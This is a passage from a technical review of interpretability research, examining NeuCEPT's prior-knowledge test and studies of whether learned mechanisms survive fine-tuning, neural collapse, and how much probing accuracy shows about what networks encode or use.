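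Linear probes on the two LeNets provide a check that doesn't depend on NeuCEPT. These probes predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, much as an output neuron does. The digit probes separated the two networks while the even/odd probes barely did, so the digit knowledge remained easier to read in the PKT network than in the control, even though the second round of training could have erased it. An explanation method that found no difference between the networks would therefore have missed a real one. The control might still encode the digits in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

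Vu and colleagues also applied NeuCEPT to networks without planted mechanisms, including CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. CheXNet labelled 2,978 images as pneumonia, and 60.6% of those labels were correct. Among these images, NeuCEPT found a group of 150 for which only 36.7% of the labels were correct. The network's heat maps suggested that it generally relied on areas outside the lungs when it raised the false alarms.

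A gap of 24 percentage points is about six times the standard error for a random group of 150, so chance is an unlikely explanation even if the researchers looked at several groups. The finding would help a hospital identify predictions to double-check. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the group might just contain images that are hard to classify, and clustering on other neurons, or on all of them, might have found the same group.

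### How far one set of experiments goes

The same three researchers invented NeuCEPT, designed the test and chose the competing methods. This is normal for a paper that introduces a method, but their choices, such as which layers and precision levels to use, could have unintentionally favoured NeuCEPT. They present the main results as plots rather than tables of entropies, so later researchers cannot easily compare a new method with the original scores.

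Vu and colleagues do not mention repeated trainings or error bars, so chance differences between networks might account for some or all of the gap between the PKT network and the control. They do mention 50 iterations of the knockoff procedure, which is random and can select different neurons in two runs on the same network. Repeating the procedure reduces this variation but does not measure the variation between networks.

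The networks are also very small by current standards. The digit experiment is more convincing than the photograph experiment because its result was clearer and the second round of training could change every layer. It supports only the conclusion that, for this pair of LeNets, NeuCEPT found digit structure that the prior training had made more prominent. The photograph experiment suggests that the approach extends to a somewhat larger network, but it adds only modest support because its result was less distinct and some of the weights were frozen.

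### Later work on NeuCEPT

Vu and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in September 2022, prepared a version in conference format, and made their code public. But no one seems to have published a replication of the prior-knowledge test or used it in a later paper to evaluate a different explanation method.

The most informative follow-up is *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which My T. Thai, one of the inventors of NeuCEPT, co-wrote. *NeurFlow*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a method that finds groups of important neurons and traces the connections between groups in different layers. Cao and colleagues compared the method with NeuCEPT on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, two much larger image classifiers trained to recognise 1,000 classes.

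One experiment tested whether importance scores predict what happens when neurons are switched off. The researchers recorded the 50 image patches that activated a target neuron most strongly. They then switched off combinations of neurons in the preceding layer and counted how many of those patches stayed at the top of the list. If the scores are good, switching off high-scoring neurons should change the list more than switching off low-scoring ones. Integrated Gradients predicted these changes better than most of the alternatives, while knockoff scores did poorly.

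This order is the reverse of what NeuCEPT's design would suggest, but the two papers use scores for different purposes. Knockoffs are meant to select a set of variables with few false discoveries, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a neuron with twice the score has twice the effect. The targets also differed, since NeuCEPT looks for neurons related to the network's answer rather than to a single neuron in the next layer.

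A second experiment by Cao and colleagues casts more doubt on NeuCEPT. They took a misclassified image for each of three classes and used NeuCEPT and NeurFlow to find important neurons in a late block of ResNet50. They grouped each method's neurons in the same way, then switched off the two groups most active for the image. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", switching off NeuCEPT's groups did not change the predicted probabilities, but switching off NeurFlow's groups changed them substantially. For "bee", switching off either method's groups altered the prediction.

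Redundancy, as with neurons A and C, could only partly explain why removing the neurons NeuCEPT selected had no effect, because removing a smaller set that NeurFlow found in the same layer did have an effect. Three images are too few to estimate how often NeuCEPT fails in this way, but they suggest that the strong influence Vu and colleagues found with their noise test may not carry over to larger networks.

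The methods also differ in which neurons they identify as important. Cao and colleagues had NeuCEPT, NeurFlow and an older method, NeuronMCT, each select the same number of neurons, then measured how much the selections overlapped, with 1 meaning they were identical.

| Pair of methods | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeuronMCT and NeurFlow | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |
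| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |

NeuCEPT shared only about half of its neurons with either NeurFlow or NeuronMCT. Agreement between those two doesn't prove they are correct, since two methods can share a bias, and NeuCEPT may have found relevant neurons that both missed.

Cao and colleagues evaluated their connection scores by switching neurons off because they were working "without the ground truth". They could have obtained some ground truth by prior-knowledge training. For example, a researcher could merge the many dog breeds among the 1,000 classes into a single class for a second round of training. Running both methods on the resulting network would show which recovers the breeds, and whether the method that finds the more influential neurons also finds the more informative ones.

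## Evidence on whether a learned mechanism survives further training

Vu and colleagues write that certain mechanisms "are expected to be embedded and used" in a PKT network. Copying the weights guarantees neither. After the second round of training, the even/odd LeNet's knowledge of the digits could be in any of four conditions:

- The network reuses it, by working out which digit the picture shows and then sorting that digit into even or odd.
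- The knowledge is still there but idle. The layers distinguish a 4 from an 8, but the answer comes from something else, such as a pattern of strokes that happens to be common in even digits.
- A small added transformation covers it. Most of the network still works out the digit, but a few changed neurons alter the result before it reaches the output.
- Training has overwritten it, and the network no longer tells the digits apart well.

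All four networks could answer equally well, but an explanation method that reports digits would be right about the first network and wrong about the second and fourth. It would be right about the third only if the added transformation uses the digit.

### A counting task with a shortcut

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, ran an early controlled test of what fine-tuning does to an existing ability. They trained small transformers, with six blocks and about 3 million parameters, on strings of letters generated by a fixed grammar. Each example named a task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters, and ended with the answer. The networks learned five kinds of task.

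The researchers then fine-tuned each network for 10,000 steps to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. Where it holds, a network can get the right count by counting the a's, which it has already learned to do, and adding one. Its answers on strings where the correlation doesn't hold show whether it used this shortcut.

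Three settings varied between runs. The regularity held in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the fine-tuning strings. The letter to count during pretraining was b in 0.1% of examples and a in 99.9%, b in 10% and a in 90%, or b in 30% and a in 50%. The fine-tuning learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was either a tenth or a hundredth of the average rate during pretraining.

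The pretraining frequencies determine which abilities a network has when it starts the new task. A network that often counted b's already has an ability that works on every string. A network that rarely counted b's has to rely on counting a's, which gives the right answer only if the regularity holds. Jain and colleagues call the first ability strongly relevant and the second weakly relevant.

When b's had been rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned networks generally did well only on strings with the regularity that allowed the shortcut. Their accuracy at counting a's soon collapsed, so judging by the answers alone, fine-tuning had destroyed that ability. When b's had been common, the networks learned to count them properly even if most of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut, and they kept more of their accuracy on a's.

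### Four checks inside the network

Jain and colleagues first tested whether the ability to count a's was really gone by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They estimated how much deleting each neuron would reduce the error on counting a's, then deleted the neurons with the highest estimates. In networks fine-tuned on the shortcut at the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, and accuracy on the new task fell. They call this kind of small, local change from fine-tuning a wrapper around the older ability.

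The counting procedure was almost certainly still in the network before the pruning, because deleting 15 neurons out of thousands is too small a change to be likely to create one. The researchers did use correct counts of a's to choose the neurons, which is why the pruning might have created the ability instead of uncovering it.

Next they trained linear probes on the output of each block. In most settings, the probes recovered the number of a's about as well as they had before fine-tuning, and accuracy varied across blocks in a similar way. Accuracy dropped only when they used the higher learning rate with a weakly relevant ability.

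The third check used attention maps. A transformer's attention heads move information between positions in the text, and an attention map shows which positions a head takes information from. These maps are easiest to read in networks whose weights come from a compiled program, so the researchers made such networks with a tool called Tracr. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the heads still took information from the a's. The pattern changed only when the learning rate was higher and the data did not allow the shortcut.

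The last check, reverse fine-tuning, trains the network on its original task again and measures how many steps the old ability takes to return. If the ability survived, it should return in fewer steps than a network without it would need to learn the task. The baseline here was a network that had learned to count b's and was then trained on a's, so it already had some ability to count.

| Starting point | Steps until the network counted a's well |
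|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network, strongly relevant ability | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned network, weakly relevant ability | about 3,000 |
| Baseline | about 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

The strongly relevant case is convincing. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is much smaller, which suggests that fine-tuning did some damage when the network had to build on the old ability to learn the new task.

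Jain and colleagues also tested whether the ability to count a's survived fine-tuning, this time without deletion or retraining. In pretraining, the counting task had three names, one shared by all letters and two used only for a's. They fine-tuned the network to count b's under the shared name, after which it could no longer count a's under that name. If b's had been common enough in pretraining, it still counted a's perfectly under either of the other names, so the ability must have remained intact.

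The researchers also tried to remove the ability deliberately by training networks to give the number of b's when the task called for the number of a's. Probes could still recover the number of a's, and the networks relearned the original task about as quickly as networks that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning.

A test on a 91-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists. One procedure reduced twists to 12% of its stories, the same share as for a model that had never been trained on stories with twists. The researchers then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had twists, compared with 31% of the other model's. These figures are noisy because another model judged which stories had twists, but the gap is large.

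### Why learning rate and relevance matter

Training moves weights in whatever direction reduces the error. If an existing ability nearly solves the new task, a small change removes most of the error, and the weights then move little further. If the ability only partly fits the task, training has to change more of it. A higher learning rate damages the ability more because each step moves the weights further, including weights that did not need to change.

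In the compiled networks, whether the original mechanism survived depended on the learning rate used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, reverse fine-tuning restored the ability to count a's even at a rate of 0.0001, but the ability did not return after fine-tuning at 0.1. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a compiled network that sorted letters and then read off the fifth largest, training it to report a different position in the order. A rate of 0.0001 changed only the reading step and left the sorting intact, while higher rates could destroy the sorting.

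Whether a mechanism survives also depends on how long the further training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent forms, then fine-tuned them on data that used only half of these forms. The networks quickly stopped producing the excluded forms. But they still correctly interpreted an excluded form when it appeared earlier in a string, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

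Their explanation is that two different processes move the weights. Stopping the excluded forms requires a consistent push. With the optimiser they used, Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, so a consistent push moves it a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. The representations decay through random noise in the steps, which partly cancels out and moves a weight only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

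$$t_{\text{behaviour}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make the second task take ten times as many steps to learn, but make the old representations last a hundred times as long. The network then spends much longer in a state where it has learned the new task and still has the old knowledge. Curves from three learning rates fit both predictions.

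Luo and colleagues also found that weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, can speed up the loss, while pulling them towards their pretrained values can delay or prevent it. In a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone, French output almost disappeared well before 100 steps, but the model's representations of French broke down only after that point.

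This evidence doesn't match prior-knowledge training exactly. The excluded forms were absent from the fine-tuning data, whereas an even/odd network still sees all ten digits and is rewarded for treating 4 and 8 alike. That could make its representations of those digits more similar, so the knowledge might fade sooner than we would expect from noise alone.

The overlap between old and new material also affects whether old knowledge survives further training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a transformer that memorised two sets of invented biographies and then learned a third. When the new biographies overlapped with both old sets, the transformer slowly lost the old facts. When they overlapped with only one set, recall of the other set collapsed even though the knowledge survived, so a sudden drop in performance can be less serious than a slow one.

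### From brackets to English

These studies mostly test whether an old ability persists. Prior-knowledge training also requires the network to use that ability for the new task, and the best evidence on whether networks do so comes from language models first trained on an artificial language.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a 160-million-parameter model for 500 steps on strings of brackets and then for 10,000 steps on English web text. The strings had 64 types of bracket, and every opened bracket had to close, but pairs of different types could cross, as in "([)]". Training on brackets first helped the model learn English. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less training text to reach the same performance as one trained without the brackets.

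One experiment tested whether a model trained on brackets and then on English still used what it had learned from the brackets. Before the English training, the researchers identified the half of the model's attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After the English training, they disabled the other half and measured how well the model predicted English. It did better with only the bracket heads than with a random half of the heads or with only the non-bracket heads. The full model did better still, so other heads contributed too.

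This shows that the bracket heads remained important, but not that they still did the same thing. They could have become useful for English because training reshaped them. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, came closer to tracking a particular mechanism by studying the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. If "b" came immediately before "c" earlier in a text, the circuit predicts "c" the next time "b" appears. One head records which token came immediately before each position, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find the "c" that followed the earlier "b".

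Researchers trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, replaced its vocabulary, input layer and output layer, and trained it on English again. In three repetitions of the second round, the induction heads ended up in almost the same positions as in the first round. In three runs that started from the same random weights, no induction head appeared in the same position twice.

They then tested what the circuit contributed. After 30 million words of the second round, a random network given only the circuit's heads and the first layer showed 79% of the full head start. With six other heads in place of the circuit's, it showed 37%. Replacing the circuit with random weights in the pretrained model left only 6%. A circuit the researchers built by hand, without copying any trained weights, gave the full head start. These results are strong evidence that the later stage of training reused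 the earlier mechanism.

The benefit was temporary, though. The pretrained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 45% lower than the random network's after 10 million words but only 1% lower after 300 million. Most of the gap closed as the random network formed its own induction circuit. So a prior-knowledge training (PKT) network can keep and use its mechanism while the difference between it and the control network shrinks.

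Fittschen and colleagues found no induction circuit in models trained on brackets, so the heads that Hu and colleagues tracked probably did something else, which nobody has identified. Fittschen and colleagues also cite a replication in which the advantage from brackets was inconsistent across model sizes and languages. Studies also disagree on which layers carry the benefit of artificial data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that resetting the attention layers did the most harm, while *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that the MLP layers, the other main type, were more useful for natural language. A builder should therefore not assume that the prior knowledge is in the layer that seems most natural.

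### Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

Other researchers have compared circuits in ordinary language models before and after fine-tuning. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that recent work suggested fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to existing circuitry. Later results vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each pair shared eight of its ten top-ranked connections, but only around 520 to 640 of the top 1,000. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), base and instruction-tuned models shared between 8.5% and 29% of the 200 neurons in a circuit, although the circuits stayed concentrated in the same layers. Fine-tuning appears to have replaced most of the circuit.

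Two circuits for the same task can share few neurons even when the model has not been retrained. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuit for each input with the circuit for the whole task in one unchanged model. The typical overlap was about 4% for neurons and 78% to 89% for larger components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found pairs of mechanisms for the same task that shared only 4% to 6% of their connections. Low overlap after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the circuit-finding method more than the training.

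*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that base and instruction-tuned models shared about 65% of their top-ranked connections. Circuits for two versions of the task within the same model shared 66% to 71%, so fine-tuning had changed the circuit only slightly more than switching task versions did.

High overlap between the circuits found before and after training does not establish that the model's behaviour stayed the same. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), training a small model to be less biased left 98% of the top-ranked connections in place, even though this kind of training can reduce biased behaviour. A wrapper that changed the output but left the original mechanism intact would produce this pattern. In a larger model, one circuit had no overlap after the same training.

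*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that training a 3-billion-parameter model on correct answers disrupted its circuits more than training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Prior-knowledge training uses the more disruptive method, training on correct answers.

### What freezing secures in the 2022 networks

Vu and colleagues froze the early layers of the photograph network to preserve the prior knowledge. Freezing preserves it within those layers at any learning rate and for any length of training. If a probe could tell cats from dogs at the sixth convolution before the second round of training, it still can afterwards.

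But freezing does not force the later layers to use that information. The remaining convolutions can stop distinguishing cats from dogs, or rely on a cue such as fur, which indicates an animal but not which one. Jain and colleagues often found wrappers in the second half of a network, roughly the part that was trainable here. Vu and colleagues tested layers in that part, so freezing did not ensure that the class information survived there.

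Freezing layers also made the comparison less even. The control network had no frozen layers, so some of the difference between the two networks could come from the freezing itself. The longer-trained control suggested earlier would also solve this problem if the researcher froze the same layers after its first round of training.

In the digit network, which had no frozen layers, whether the learned mechanism survives depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps in the second round of training. Vu and colleagues report neither. Their digit probes make it unlikely that the second round completely overwrote the prior knowledge, but that knowledge could still be in use, idle or under a wrapper.

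Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect that a network uses the mechanism it learned earlier. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied the same order of training, with detailed labels first and coarse ones second. It proved that, for data with a certain structure, coarse labels teach a network only the features common to a class, while detailed labels also teach rarer features. The rarer features improve accuracy on hard pictures in the coarse task, so the network must be using them. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) found in experiments that the benefit depends on a meaningful hierarchy of labels and good alignment between the detailed and coarse ones.

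The digit task meets only part of this condition. A digit's identity always determines whether it is even, so the prior ability is strongly relevant in Jain and colleagues' terms. But the grouping means little visually, because the even digits share no obvious shape. Animals and objects are more natural groups, but there are also more shortcuts for telling them apart without using the ten classes. The photograph network therefore seems more likely to have knowledge it doesn't use.

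### Checks before treating the prior task as ground truth

A builder can largely determine whether the mechanism survived with a few tests that take little compute. One is to reattach the output layer that weight transfer discarded. If the prior model's ten output neurons still classify the digits correctly from the PKT network's activations, the representation has hardly changed. If they fail, a new linear probe can show whether the information is still there in a different form. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes forgetting in the representation from forgetting in the readout, the final step that turns the representation into an answer, in this way.

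The builder should probe every layer, not only the one under test, and repeat the measurement during the second round of training. A curve that is still falling when training stops is a sign that the result depends on the stopping point. A lower learning rate, less weight decay or a pull towards the prior weights would help preserve the knowledge.

Reverse fine-tuning is another way to check whether the mechanism survived. The builder trains the PKT network and the control to name digits, at the same low learning rate, and compares how many steps each needs. If the PKT network is no faster, there is little reason to treat the prior task as ground truth.

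None of these tests shows that the network uses the digits, and protecting the weights does not ensure that it does. Luo and colleagues used a pull towards the pretrained weights to preserve representations of forms that the network no longer produced. To test for use, the builder still has to erase the differences among digits that share an answer, as described earlier. As a control, removing the same number of random directions from the activations would show how much damage comes from removing directions in general.

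This test has to be run early enough in the network. The LeNet's last hidden layer affects the answer only through the difference between the two output neurons' totals, so most of what distinguishes a 4 from an 8 in that layer cannot affect the answer, even if the network identified the digit earlier and used it. The 120-neuron layer before it is a better place to test, because the network could still combine evidence about particular digits in the layer that follows. If accuracy holds up when the test is run there and in earlier layers, the network probably doesn't use the digit's identity to produce its answer.

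## Evidence on what a network learns without the prior task

Prior-knowledge training also assumes that the control network has what Vu and colleagues call "no knowledge on the original labels", so a non-redundant method should not find the digits in it. For some competing methods, the difference in cluster entropy between the two networks was around zero at certain layers, and Vu and colleagues counted this against those methods.

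The control network never received the digit labels, but it may still have learned to tell the digits apart. The even digits have no shape in common, and some of them look much like odd ones. A network must detect whether a small loop is closed at the top to classify a 4 as even and a 9 as odd, and it needs other features to separate 8 from 3. Features that separate every such pair might be nearly enough to identify each digit.

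### Neural collapse

Research on neural collapse suggests the opposite. If training continues after a network classifies every training picture correctly, the last-layer activations for pictures with the same label converge towards a single point. If this collapse were complete, the last layer of an even/odd network would give pictures of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 the same activations, and no clustering method could separate these digits there.

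Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the collapse removes such detail. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The pairs were based on the order in which the dataset lists its classes, not on visual similarity. They then trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training pictures.

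For each pair of original classes $i$ and $j$, they calculated the average squared distance between the last-layer activations $h$ of their pictures:

$$D_{ij} = \operatorname{mean}\,\lVert h(a) - h(b)\rVert^2$$

The mean runs over every picture $a$ in class $i$ and every picture $b$ in class $j$. Pictures from the same original class drew together early in training, although no label marked those classes. Airplanes and dogs drew together later, but airplanes remained closer to each other than to dogs after the training error reached zero, and even after 1,000 passes through the data. The collapse was therefore incomplete, since complete collapse would make an airplane as close to a dog as to another airplane.

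### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues next measured how much of the original labelling they could reconstruct from the last layer. For each of the five merged classes, they reduced the layer's activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together, and then used a clustering algorithm to split the points into two groups. This gave ten reconstructed labels, and they trained a linear classifier to predict these from the network's activations. Because the clusters had no names, they tried the possible ways of matching clusters to classes and kept the best match.

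The classifier correctly identified the original class of more than 93% of the test pictures, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the clustering had split each merged class at random, even a perfect classifier of the merged classes would have scored only about 50%. The procedure used the fact that each merged class contained two original ones, but it used the original labels only to match the clusters and score the result.

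The merged labels may have forced the network to learn most of this. To tell "airplane or dog" from "cat or ship", it has to distinguish dogs from cats and airplanes from ships. Even/odd training requires similar distinctions, such as telling a 4 from a 9. Animal/object training requires far fewer, because a network can group cats with dogs without telling them apart.

The tasks also differ in how much information about the class their labels leave out. Five equally common labels provide 2.32 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten classes, so Yang and colleagues had to recover only 1 bit. An even/odd label provides 1 bit and leaves 2.32 to recover, so we can't infer from their 93% how well the same procedure would recover digits from an even/odd network.

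### Two theorems with different conclusions

Yang and colleagues also proved that a simple network can keep groups apart even when they share a label. Their data come from four groups. Each example is its group's mean plus random noise, $x = \mu^{(p)} + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ is normal with variance $\kappa^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The four means are perpendicular and all have length $\tau$. Groups 1 and 2 share the label $+1$, and groups 3 and 4 share the label $-1$.

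The network has one hidden layer, with activations $h(x)$, and gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer. Take two examples $x_1$ and $x_2$ from group 1 and a third, $x_3$, from group 2. With high probability, after training,

$$\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \ll \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_3)\rVert$$

so the two groups form separate clusters although they have the same label. The proof works by showing that the neurons align with the group means much more than with the noise in individual examples.

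The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The noise must be small compared with the distance between the means, so the groups are already well separated in the input. The number of training examples must be much smaller than $d^{1/3}$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so $d^{1/3}$ is about 14.5, but the dataset has 50,000 training pictures. The theorem also covers only an early part of training, with a simplified loss and fixed output weights, so it doesn't explain why the detail survived 1,000 passes through the data.

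Hong and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they assumed that the subclasses share a feature. In their model, every ordinary picture in a class contains this common feature and a feature specific to one of $k$ subclasses. The common feature therefore appears about $k$ times as often as any specific one, and under coarse labels its detectors grow about $k$ times as fast. Learning slows once the common feature is enough to classify the training pictures correctly. The network's response to a specific feature is then at most on the order of $\log(d)/k$, which is close to zero when there are many subclasses.

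These theorems are compatible because the groups in the first have no common feature for the network to rely on. Even digits are more like those groups, while animals are more like the subclasses in the second theorem. Five or six subclasses are too few for the second theorem to apply directly, but the results suggest that an even/odd control network is more likely to keep the fine classes than an animal/object network.

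CIFAR-100 sorts 100 classes into 20 natural groups. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 group labels, the network mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both separate from buses and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When they grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the network separated the classes much better.

### When training discards the detail

Similarity between the classes isn't the only factor. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) ran probably the closest experiment to the even/odd control in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 pictures only by whether their class number was even or odd, so each label covered five largely unrelated classes.

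They tracked how much a separate small network could learn about the original class from the last layer:

$$I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) - L_{CE}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the class $Y$ before seeing the activations $Z$, and $L_{CE}$ is the small network's average prediction error on test pictures, measured in bits. The information about the original classes rose at first, although the training did not require it. It began to fall around the 100th pass through the data, until the last layer held no usable information about the class except whether its number was even or odd.

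This happened at an initial learning rate of 0.1 with 128 pictures per training step. At a learning rate of 0.01, or with 256 or more pictures per step, the information rose and stayed. The network trained at 0.01 was 95.8% accurate, and two networks trained at higher rates were 96.5% and 96.8% accurate. It is therefore hard to tell from accuracy which kind of control network a researcher has.

Yang and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 and a learning rate of 0.1 in their main experiment, but their network retained the detail. Their five pairs may have required more of it than two groups of five. The measurements also differed. t-SNE depends on which pictures are nearest neighbours, so it can reveal groups that are only slightly apart, while a small network trained to predict the class may miss them. Kleinman and colleagues show that their measure can only underestimate the information present,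 so a reading of zero doesn't rule out a small amount.

What a network learns also depends on its design. Yang and colleagues repeated the distance measurements on VGG-18, a network from the same family as the VGG11 used for prior-knowledge training. VGG-18 showed only the collapse, with no sign of the original classes even early in training, and they could not explain why. The assumption about the control is therefore probably safer for the photograph experiment, which used a VGG network and natural groups, than for the digit experiment, which had the clearer result.

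These measurements all concern the last layer. Kleinman and colleagues also trained small networks on a task in which the input described a board of red and green squares and two coloured targets, one on the left and one on the right. The network had to choose the side whose target matched the board's main colour. It needed the colour only to work out the side, and information about the colour faded in the deeper layers until almost none remained in the last. An even/odd control network might likewise identify digits in its middle layers but retain no information about them in its last layer.

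Results on the same task partly support prior-knowledge training. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained the networks to name the colour and then switched to the main task, the last layer kept a significant amount of colour information. A prior task can therefore leave a lasting difference between two networks even if both use the same information along the way. On CIFAR-100, though, the advantage from first training on the fine labels did not last, and information about those labels declined during training on the coarse labels.

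### What the gap between the networks measures

If the control network does recognise digits, a method that finds them there is reporting real structure. The comparison would nevertheless penalise it, because cluster entropy cannot fall below zero:

$$\text{gap} = \text{entropy}_{\text{control}} - \text{entropy}_{\text{PKT}} \le \text{entropy}_{\text{control}}$$

The better a method is at finding digits in the control, the smaller the largest gap it can achieve. Suppose that both networks recognise digits and use them, and two methods get these invented scores, in bits:

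| | Control network | PKT network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Method Y | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A larger gap does not by itself make a method better. Method Y's gap is four times as large as Method X's, but Method Y misses most of the digit structure in the control and almost half of it in the PKT network. Method X is nearly right about both networks.

A defender of the test could argue that it needs only a difference between the networks. Even if the control has learned something about digits, the PKT network was explicitly trained on them, so a good method should detect that it has learned more. This argument is reasonable when evidence from outside the method shows a difference at the layer under test, as Vu and colleagues' digit probes do for the two LeNets. At a layer where the probes find no difference, a gap of zero may be the correct result.

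The reply justifies checking whether a method gives the PKT network a lower entropy than the control, by more than chance differences between trainings would produce. But it gives no reason to prefer a method with a gap of 0.8 bits to one with a gap of 0.2 unless we know how large the real difference is.

The probes also measure only what a network encodes, which it may not use. If neither network uses the digits, the correct gap for a non-redundant method is close to zero, even if the probe results differ widely.

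### Information that the task cannot use

Networks can encode information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of networks on sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer, and a second set on the same number of ordinary sentences. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense.

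For one design, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on the other. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from word vectors (lists of numbers representing words), which the researchers had taken from earlier training on other text. When they started the same design with random word vectors and trained it on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. A PKT network could likewise keep its digit knowledge from earlier training without needing it for the present task.

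A network can encode information irrelevant to its task even without earlier training on that information. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task, saying whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell whether a string contained a "c" considerably more often than chance, although the letter had nothing to do with the answer. Networks with smaller internal representations encoded less of this irrelevant information. A LeNet has 84 neurons in its last hidden layer for a two-way answer, so it has plenty of capacity to encode information it doesn't need.

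A probe can also succeed by learning the property itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe has to memorise them. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity. They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on a language model called ELMo:

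| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large probe scored only a tenth of a point higher on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Other researchers have questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks look nothing like natural language. The word "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but a separate test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions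 the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe and not from the network's representations.

Vu and colleagues applied linear probes, the more selective kind, to both LeNets. If the digit probes had learned the digits for themselves, they should have done about equally well on each network. The difference in accuracy between the networks is therefore better evidence than either accuracy alone, though still only evidence about encoding. Hewitt and Liang's control task would be hard to apply here because it relies on words recurring in new sentences, whereas every handwritten digit is different. Probing the raw pixels or an untrained LeNet would be a more practical baseline.

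### Erasing the digits

The erasure test described earlier measures more directly whether a network uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of test to linguistic properties in the language model BERT. How accurately a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much removing it affected performance on the task. Accurate digit probes are therefore weak evidence that either LeNet uses the digits.

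A small example shows why erasing the differences among digits that share an answer can reveal that a network uses those differences. One layer has five neurons, one for each even digit. Each neuron's activation is 1 for its own digit and 0 otherwise. The next layer has five detectors, each of which subtracts 0.5 from one neuron's activation and passes on the result if it is positive. Any positive signal makes the network answer "even".

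For a picture of a 4, one detector passes on 0.5 and the network answers correctly. Erasing the differences among even digits sets all five activations to their average, 0.2. Every detector then gets $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ and passes on nothing, so the network loses its evidence that the digit is even. If the next layer added the five activations instead, the total would stay at 1 and the answer would not change. A probe would find the even digit from the original activations in either network, but only the network with detectors depends on that information.

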